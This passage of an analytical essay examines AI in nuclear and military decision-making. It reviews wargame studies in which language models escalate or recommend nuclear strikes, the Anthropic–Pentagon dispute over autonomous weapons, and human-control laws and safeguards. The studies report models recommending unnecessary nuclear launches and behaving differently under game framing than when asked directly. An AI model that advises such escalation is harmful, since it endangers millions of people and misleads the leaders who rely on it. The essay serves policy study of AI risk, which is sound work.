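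Game theorists would expect the first of these effects. In the last round, neither side has any future cooperation to protect, so each has a reason to strike, and a player who foresees this has a reason to strike earlier. The models may have responded sensibly to a game with a fixed end. A real crisis can also have deadlines, but a leader who uses a nuclear weapon just before one still has to live with the consequences afterward.

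The differences between models are better evidence for the system view. In one of Payne's scenarios, which tested a state's credibility with its allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond signalling. The rules were the same, so the difference in escalation came from the models.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found a similar contrast among nine models, some newer than Payne's. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country on a single move, in the last of ten rounds, against an opponent that could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the prompt stated that the country's leaders expected to win. When the country was so far ahead that it would win without launching, GPT-5.2 recommended launching in all 30 trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. But when the country would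 otherwise lose, Opus recommended launching in 90% of trials.

Touchent also found that a model's advice could depend on the language it reasoned in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the unnecessary launch in 93% of trials when told to reason in English, but in 37% when given the same English prompt and told to reason in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs and the deaths of millions, which were not in the prompt. Four other models recommended launching in nearly every trial in every language. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. This is a reason for caution about all these experiments, since a model may do things in a game that it would refuse to recommend outside one.

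*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reported much milder results with a different method. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models chose from a short list of responses. The escalation scenarios named a real nuclear-armed state and offered five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. They chose threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

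GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes it possible to compare their designs.

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Reached rung 450 in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | Reached rung 450 in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Touchent, guaranteed victory and no retaliation | 93–100% of trials |
| Jensen and colleagues, escalation scenarios | Under 2% of answers |

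These figures are not strictly comparable, because Payne's cover whole games and the others cover single decisions. Even so, the range is far too wide to support any general statement about how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons. The rate depends on the model, the prompt and the game, and a test's designer can apparently get almost any rate by changing the incentives. The newest models in these studies are no longer their makers' latest, and there seems to be no published crisis game with the current generation. The older results are a poor basis for guessing whether newer models are more or less restrained.

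### What people do in similar games

No people played the scenarios in Payne's study, although the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than "humans in the same scenarios". Payne contrasts the models with real leaders, who have observed a taboo against nuclear use since 1945, but a leader knows that the victims will be real. A fairer comparison would be with people playing the same game for the same points, since many people who would never fire a real nuclear weapon use them in video games.

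Earlier experiments give only a partial answer. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight imaginary nations, according to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all the models tended to escalate at first and that most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, though peaceful actions were more common. It also reports that Xu and colleagues found much the same in 2025 with 12 newer models. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did include people, comparing language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. There were 214 experts, according to the blog post *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?* The models could be more aggressive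 than the experts, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario. But as Jensen and colleagues point out, that game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether people would have been slower to use them.

People sometimes launch when a game allows it, as some groups did in Schneider's crisis games. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay reports some agreement between people and models. Keay gave a language model information on military doctrine, historical cases and detailed scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use tended to occur when a state was about to lose a regional war, well before its own survival was in doubt, and usually involved a few weapons aimed at military targets. Keay's exercises with human players pointed to the same threshold. But Keay gives no rates, so the results don't show whether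 people and models use nuclear weapons equally often.

The claim that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons therefore remains untested. Having officials play Payne's game under Payne's rules would be a fairly cheap test. If they also reached battlefield nuclear use in most games, Payne's results would be evidence about the game rather than about the models. If they stopped much earlier, the system view would have a much stronger case.

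### Models as advisers

The simulations could matter even if, as critics often argue, no state would let a chatbot launch a missile. Singer expects leaders to keep the launch decision, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will make it. Payne agrees that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but told Axios that models are already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists". In the essay *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne also expects models to be used soon in lower-level combat decisions.

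If a language model only advises, experiments can show that it is dangerous without showing that it would choose nuclear war. It could describe an ambiguous move as hostile, put a nuclear threat near the top of its list of options or, like the players in Payne's game, never propose a concession. Jensen and colleagues worry that software which proposes nuclear threats as readily as their models did could make such threats seem more normal.

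The human-decision view's strongest point here is that advice of this kind harms nobody until a person acts on it. People choose the model, write the prompt, decide how much weight to give the answer, and can ask for arguments against it. But supporters of the system view can reply that people can correct a model's tendency only if they notice it, and that bad advice is harder to notice than a false alarm. American officers in 1979 could check a warning against satellite data, but such data cannot show whether a threat is unwise.

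Experience would not reveal the tendency either. Suppose that human advisers recommend a nuclear threat in 10% of serious crises and a language model recommends one in 20%. By the usual statistical standards, it would take about 200 crises with each kind of adviser to detect the difference reliably, and a leader may face only one or two. The missed-error rate in the model described earlier could therefore be high even among careful people, and automation bias would raise it further. The forum post *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an experiment in which an AI system advised participants during a crisis like Petrov's, and reports evidence that they relied on it too much.

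A model's record of restraint can also be misleading. In Payne's games, Claude and Gemini had access to GPT-5.2's recent moves and repeatedly forecast that it would remain restrained, shortly before it escalated and beat them. A general staff that had tested the same model in exercises with no deadline could have drawn the same conclusion. This is a reason to test an adviser under pressure, in several scenarios and with different wording, before anyone relies on it.

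Asking a model the same question several times can show whether its answer is partly due to chance. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. A president who saw only one of those answers might mistake it for a considered judgement. Repetition does not expose a consistent tendency, however. Of the eight models, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

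## Anthropic, the Pentagon and fully autonomous weapons

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude, Anthropic's language model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. The company's objection to such weapons was about the system itself, as it said that current models were not reliable enough. The Pentagon argued for the opposite rule on the basis of who should be responsible, saying that the armed forces and the elected government should decide how to use what they buy.

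### What each side wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest public record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin quotes emails and memos from both sides. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for tasks such as analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block a request.

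In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the department to put similar wording in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. As Amodei pointed out, these threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

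Amodei refused publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day "prove critical for our national defense", but that today's models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, and to help it switch suppliers if it preferred.

On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Both men allowed up to six months to phase out the technology. The war with Iran began the next day, and American forces used Claude in it through Maven.

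The formal notice Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of defence contracts, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Two days earlier, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had signed a memo calling the company an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

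### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that the law in question was meant for sabotage by an adversary, and that there was no evidence of such sabotage. The government was expected to fight the ruling, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

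The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September it upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

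On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The two sides had evidently not settled by then. Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, even though Lin struck down the other designation and the wider boycott. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is fit to control a weapon.

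### Whether the models are reliable enough

Anthropic's argument is strongest as a warning from the people who know the product best. Amodei told the Pentagon in a January email that the limits came from studying how "these particular models behave", including their failure modes, not from second-guessing military expertise. No human checks a fully autonomous weapon's decisions, so its machine error rate, *e*, must be low in battle, even though an enemy will be trying to raise *e* and nobody can fully test the weapon beforehand. The simulated crises give another reason for doubt, since GPT-5.2's restraint in one setting was a poor predictor of its behaviour in another.

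The government's lawyers made a similar point for a different purpose, telling Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. They argued that the Pentagon therefore had to trust the supplier, and that it no longer trusted Anthropic. If testing is that limited, it is hard to see how the Pentagon could be confident about a model that chooses whom to kill. It is not quite contradictory to fear sabotage and still rely on tests, because ordinary errors may show up in tests, whereas a saboteur would design a fault to escape them. But plenty of ordinary errors also escape tests, as the Patriot's history shows.

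Amodei's claim has gaps too. In his statement, he doesn't give an error rate or say what rate would be good enough. The models' error rate should be compared with that of soldiers, who also shoot the wrong people, especially when they are tired or frightened. His claim about today's models will also become outdated as the models improve, which he seems to accept. And limiting Claude's use wouldn't affect the simpler image-recognition software that could guide an autonomous drone.

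Anthropic also objected because AI could be abused. In an essay that January, Amodei called for firm limits to prevent abuses of AI within democracies, including "AI-enabled totalitarianism". This concern is closer to the poor-judgement reply, because a perfectly reliable weapon would make such abuse easier. Even if the models passed a test good enough for Anthropic to drop its objection about reliability, its concern about abuse would remain.

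### How much damage before someone can stop it

How reliable a weapon needs to be depends on what happens when it fails. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, who co-wrote the 2019 study of nuclear automation, argues that the danger of an autonomous weapon depends on how much damage it can do before a person can correct it. When a person approves each target, a fault may cause one wrongful attack before somebody notices and stops. A fully autonomous weapon with the same fault could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition or someone regained control. Other weapons with the same software could fail in the same way at the same time.

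Scharre's best-known example is the American firm Knight Capital, whose faulty trading software lost about $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. No single trade was a disaster, but the software made a huge number before staff could stop it.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a faulty launcher carries 16 missiles and fires one at a wrong target every 20 seconds. A supervisor who can shut it down within a minute limits the damage to about three missiles. If the enemy has jammed the radio link for an hour, the launcher will fire all 16. If 50 launchers have the same software and meet the same conditions, they could fire 800, though the software is equally faulty in all three cases.

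This seems a better guide than asking only whether a person approves each target. An automatic gun that protects a ship in empty sea for ten minutes may be less dangerous than a system that helps hurried officers approve a thousand targets in a day. Anthropic's limit would rule out using Claude in the gun but allow it in the system that helps the officers.

Scharre's measure works less well when the first mistake is already a catastrophe. The Vincennes killed 290 people in a single engagement, and nobody can recall a nuclear missile. The measure also needs to include the enemy's response. In Payne's simulated crises, opponents treated every accident as deliberate, so a person who stops a faulty weapon after three shots may still be too late to prevent retaliation.

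### Who should decide

The Pentagon's argument is about accountability and does not depend on Claude being reliable. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money, and a military court can try an officer who orders an unlawful attack. Nobody elected Amodei, and nobody outside Anthropic can easily remove him. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, wrote in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

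Another argument against supplier-written limits is practical. Commanders need to know before an operation what their tools will do, but a phrase such as "lethal autonomous warfare" is open to dispute, since it might or might not cover a missile-defence battery in automatic mode. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to this "operational uncertainty". If every supplier wrote its own limits, a commander whose system combined software from five companies would have to comply with all five sets.

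Michael based this worry on a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. That would be a terrible arrangement in a war. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the limits, and Amodei has said repeatedly that operational decisions belong to the military. Michael also feared that the company might disable Claude during an operation. The government dropped that claim after Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden faults.

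The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Accepting the limits would therefore seem to have little practical effect on the department, which suggests that it was mainly defending a principle. It may also have feared that one supplier's limits would encourage other suppliers to set their own.

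The Pentagon's position does not follow from the human-decision view, though it sounds similar because both make people responsible. If disasters come from people's choices, that may be a reason to restrict those choices. The argument for "all lawful uses" also depends heavily on what the law forbids.

### What American rules allow

Little American law deals with fully autonomous weapons. The main rule is a Pentagon policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

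The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this phrase requires a person to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and to judge that the use is lawful. The weapon may then operate by itself, without a person in the loop. The phrase is deliberately vague, because the right amount of human involvement differs between shooting down a missile and attacking a building. But "appropriate" could become as meaningless as "positive human control" did in air defence.

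The directive is more specific about testing, and requires developers to test the hardware and software in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon should finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it should stop or ask for further instructions. This limits the damage that worries Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The Pentagon's head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief in the first and the acquisition chief in the second. Some weapons that defend bases and ships under human supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The reviewers know the subject well but are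 not very independent. Michael, the research chief, led the negotiations against Anthropic's limits, and he and the policy and acquisition chiefs all report to Hegseth.

The text of the directive does not appear to have changed in 2026. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still argued that the existing definitions needed an update. The organisation around the directive is changing faster. Also in July, Hegseth created a new manager for unmanned systems, as *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported. In October he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and by early December an internal memo had set deadlines for starting it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

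Hegseth could also rewrite the directive. Congress requires the department to report any change within 30 days and to submit a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons until 2029, but it has not passed a law on how reliable military AI must be. The Pentagon was asking Anthropic to rely largely on a rule that the Pentagon can change. That weakens the appeal to lawful use, though the laws of war still apply and Congress can add more laws.

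### The UN talks

International law does not fill the gap. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, more than 100 states wanted new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed for countries to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

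The convention works by consensus, so a single state can stop a proposal. The conference ended on 21 November after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. Delegates agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the talks will continue until 2028. Stanciuc and the Guardian blame Russia for the outcome, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to American opposition as well. The United States was insisting at home that the law should set the limits while apparently resisting an attempt to add to that law. A government that thinks existing law is enough can hold both positions, but they leave a supplier with doubts little beyond existing law to rely on.

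### A check or a veto

Anthropic's limit left the Pentagon free to buy from another company or build its own software, as both Amodei and Lin said, so the limit was not a veto over American weapons. A supplier's refusal becomes more like a veto when the military has no substitute, and in the short run Claude was hard to replace because it was already in use across the department and switching would take months.

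Anthropic's limit had some qualities of a good check. The company was outside the chain of command, knew how its models fail, and had stated its terms before any crisis. This made it more independent than a second launch officer who has received the same order. But the check was weak because Anthropic could not tell whether the military was obeying the limit. It was also easy to get around, as OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with it. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had all received similar contracts in 2025. If each independently had a 50% chance of refusing to supply a dangerous system, all four would refuse only one time in 16.

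The worry about accountability is still serious. Another company might use the same power to get a better price, or to stop the United States from defending an ally that the company's owners dislike. A limit is easier to defend if the company publishes it, applies it to a whole category of use and agrees it with the government before delivery, because the government can then judge the limit and buy from another supplier if it objects. Approving operations one at a time, as Michael says Anthropic proposed for exceptions, would give a private company a share in military command with no responsibility for the results.

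The limit looks like a modest safeguard against poor judgement, and the government was entitled to reject it by choosing another supplier. The wider punishment is harder to justify on safety grounds. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and trade groups told Lin that other contractors feared the same treatment. Companies that expect such losses for objecting may not report faults in their systems or raise objections of principle.

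## Human-control laws and the remedies each position recommends

Governments that resist limits on autonomous weapons have been much more willing to promise that people will control nuclear weapons. The United States has made one such promise in law and another jointly with China, and most members of the United Nations want every nuclear-armed state to do the same. Most of these promises concern the decision to launch. But people did approve the strike at Minab; the problem was the information they had and the time they took to check it.

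### What governments have promised

In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress declared it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It named three safeguards: weapons that work as intended, checks that an order is genuine, and "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, describes final authorisation as "firmly under human control" in its statement *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*.

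The text is weaker than that because it contains no ban, penalty or duty to report, and it protects the human role in carrying out a decision but not in forming one. It would still count against Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, in which a machine carries out a president's earlier choice without anyone acting in between. A Senate bill would go further and prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*.

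In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that China's official summary echoed the White House's words. This was a political statement, not a treaty. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that neither country had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

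China had been less willing to accept broader wording. Two months earlier, it did not sign a non-binding declaration in Seoul that called for human control of "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The United States had used similarly broad language in 2022, when it promised to keep a person in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. The word "informing" would cover the analyst who judges whether a warning is real, whereas the Biden–Xi statement covers only the leader who receives that judgment.

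The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23, in which member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole and urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but such resolutions do not bind states. Six of the nine opponents listed in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

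The United States, Britain and France therefore voted against a resolution that takes note of their own promises. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes an American objection to "creating a global governance regime", but it concerned a companion resolution on military AI in general. The same objection may explain the votes against the nuclear resolution. These governments may also have disliked the nuclear resolution's wider scope, or its statement that only eliminating nuclear weapons can guarantee safety.

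### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Later in the interview, Bessent described a narrower agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The narrower agreement would not cover most strikes in a war, because they are not major operations.

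*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement may not change much even if both governments keep it, because people were involved in the Minab strike, and an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a target is also involved.

An earlier summit in Washington produced less ambitious but more specific commitments. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House calls the AI talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

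The incident channel may prove more useful than the promise about human involvement. In Payne's simulated crises, no model told its opponent that an escalation was accidental, and opponents assumed it was deliberate. A channel gives a government a way to say that an escalation was an accident, though the other side still has to believe it.

### AI in American warning and command

The Pentagon does not appear to be rushing to use AI in nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that this use is "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although the Pentagon is using AI to protect the nuclear command network from cyber attack. The head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, seemed to disagree in March 2026 when he called AI "now integral" to the command's mission. The Arms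 Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes him as saying that it helps to interpret vast streams of data. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a command can rely on AI for analysis without giving it a role in a launch.

Early warning is where AI is most likely to affect a nuclear decision. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes several projects and proposals:

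- The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adopts commercial technology, plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and look for connections that analysts might miss.
- In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is a missile.
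- AI could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches.
- It could also look for odd sensor readings that suggest a fault.

Tools like these would have helped with some past errors but not others. In 1983, a program that could distinguish sunlight from a rocket engine might have prevented the false alarm that Petrov faced. In 2003, a check on speed might have shown the Patriot crews that what they took for a missile was an F/A-18. But better analysis of sensor data would not have prevented the error caused by the 46-cent chip, which corrupted messages after the sensors had collected their data.

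The test data of November 1979 are a harder case. Herbert Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have accepted the false attack as real, because a realistic exercise imitates everything the sensors would show. That seems too strong, because the satellites and radars were working in 1979 and contradicted the display. Software with direct access to them could have detected the mismatch, as the officers did, but software that received only the contaminated data would have treated the attack as real. An officer who reads only the software's conclusion may not know which data it received.

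### A person in the loop with little to check

Lin, who studies security and technology at Stanford University, offers five principles for governments considering AI in their nuclear forces:

1. People remain the most important part of nuclear command, and a promise to keep them "in the loop" should explain what they are there to do.
2. The risk of using AI depends on a country's weapons, doctrine and plans, so nobody can assess the software alone.
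3. Countries are very unlikely to reach acceptable international limits on nuclear AI, because they cannot verify them.
4. A country can reduce the risk from its own AI by being careful about where it uses it.
5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control.

The first principle shows why the existing promises are not enough. Lin imagines a system in which software processes the satellite and radar data, assesses the attack and sends the national leader a confident recommendation, with no other person involved. A person is in the loop because the leader makes the final decision, but the leader has no other information with which to judge the recommendation. This system would comply with the Biden–Xi statement, but it would clearly violate the UN resolution and probably the American promise of 2022.

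A president facing an apparent attack may have less than ten minutes, too little time to ask how the software reached its conclusion and find someone who disagrees with it. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial by Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, adds that software may supply the list of possible responses and leave out more creative ones. A president could then choose freely from that list without seeing the best option.

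Lin also describes two dangers outside nuclear command that a law about who launches nuclear weapons would not prevent. A government might let AI attack satellites in a conventional war. If the enemy also used those satellites for its nuclear forces, it could mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike. AI might also become so good at finding submarines that a country feared losing its ability to retaliate.

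### Promises that outsiders cannot verify

Traditional arms control worked partly because satellites could see submarines, silos and missile tests. Software is much easier to hide. Lin points out that inspectors would need to see the code actually running on a military computer, and that a determined government could disguise what that code does. He concludes that an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Inspectors could more easily check a physical barrier, such as a launch key that a person has to turn, but few governments would let a rival into a command bunker to look at it.

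Lin is probably right about the software, but some promises need less verification than others. A country that keeps a person between the computer and the missile reduces its own risk of an accidental launch, whatever its rivals do, so it has a good reason to keep that promise even if it suspects them of cheating. The Biden–Xi statement may therefore hold without inspectors. Limits on using AI to hunt submarines would be very hard to maintain, because the side that cheats gains a military advantage.

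An important exception is a government that fears a decapitation strike. It may think, as some Soviet planners did, that automatic retaliation makes it safer, and it could build such a system in secret. Reassuring it that its forces would survive an attack would probably do more to prevent this than getting it to sign an agreement.

### Limits, responsibility and staff

Supporters of the human-decision view want to restrict what is delegated to machines, hold commanders responsible, and ensure that the people who check the machine are well trained and sufficiently staffed. A legal ban on automated launch is the least expensive of these measures. It would also be clearer than "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard that Directive 3000.09 sets for autonomous weapons. But it would not stop a leader from approving whatever the system recommends.

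Adequate staffing would do more to make human control effective than a promise to keep people in the loop. The cuts to Central Command's civilian-harm team before Minab did not violate any such promise. Congress could set a minimum number of people to review targets, and it can count them far more easily than it can audit software.

Accountability is harder to design. Reprimanding the Patriot's tactical director would have punished someone for following the Army's training. It would make more sense to hold senior officers responsible for decisions they had time to consider, such as cutting a review team or ignoring a warning about old intelligence. Even then, people may hide their errors if every error is punished, as the cheating at Malmstrom suggests.

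### Testing and keeping AI out

People who see the risk in the machines recommend tests, reliability thresholds, and keeping some systems out of nuclear operations however skilled their users are. Reliability thresholds are difficult to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that a system makes a dangerous error less than once in 10,000 situations takes about 30,000 tests without such an error. A simulator can run that many, but only for situations its programmers thought of. A software update may also make the old results useless.

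Lin's fourth principle offers a more practical way to decide where AI belongs. He considers a use less risky if:

- mistakes would do little harm
- companies already use AI for something similar
- people have time to review the output
- there is a clear right answer to compare it with
- the rest of the system can work without the AI
- something can limit the damage if the AI fails.

Predicting which missile parts will soon break meets most of these conditions. Recommending what to do in a nuclear crisis meets very few.

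Lin suggests that the more conditions a use meets, the more sense it makes, because there is no common scale for weighing them. But a use might meet five conditions and still be a terrible idea if a single mistake could start a war. On the condition about time, Lin considers AI safer for selecting targets in advance, because people can review its choices. However, the Minab base was on a list for years and reviewers still missed the school, so having time for a review does not mean that anyone will do one properly.

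Kimball proposes technical talks among nuclear-armed states on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A machine could then stop an attack but not start one. This is sensible because a wrongly blocked launch is usually much less harmful than a mistaken one. However, a firebreak is software and can fail. Military planners would worry that an enemy could trigger it to prevent retaliation, and a reckless leader could order someone to switch it off.

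### Measures for any leader

People who take the poor-judgement reply seriously look for measures that work even when the person in charge is frightened, reckless or mistaken. One is shared launch authority, under which the president would need another official's consent. This could stop a president who wants to start a nuclear war when no attack has been reported, because there is time to consult and the second official might well refuse. But shared authority and the two-person rule both help little after a false warning, because the two people see the same evidence and have only minutes to decide.

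A reasonable compromise would require a second official's consent only for using nuclear weapons first, so a president could still respond alone to a nuclear attack. An official whom the president cannot dismiss would be a more independent check than the defence secretary, but would have to be reachable at all hours. Deciding what counts as a response to an attack would also be difficult, since a president who believed a false warning would think the country was under attack and that no consent was needed.

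Giving up launch on warning would address false alarms more directly. If leaders had planned to wait until enemy missiles landed before firing, they would have recognized every false alarm from 1979 to 1983 within about half an hour, when nothing exploded. Kimball recommends moving away from plans for prompt retaliation and declaring that nuclear weapons exist solely to deter nuclear attack. Lin observes that getting rid of silo-based missiles would reduce the risk, since nobody would need to launch them quickly to save them, though he takes no position on whether the United States should do so. The main drawback of giving up launch on warning is that a real attack might destroy any remaining silo missiles. This is easier to accept because an enemy would struggle to find all the submarines.

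Fail-safe reviews are useful for a different reason, since they can reveal problems that nobody in command has noticed. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams defines them as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. The people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand AI, so a review would need both groups. It should also cover intelligence and targeting software outside the launch system. A country can hold such a review without a treaty and without revealing anything to its rivals.

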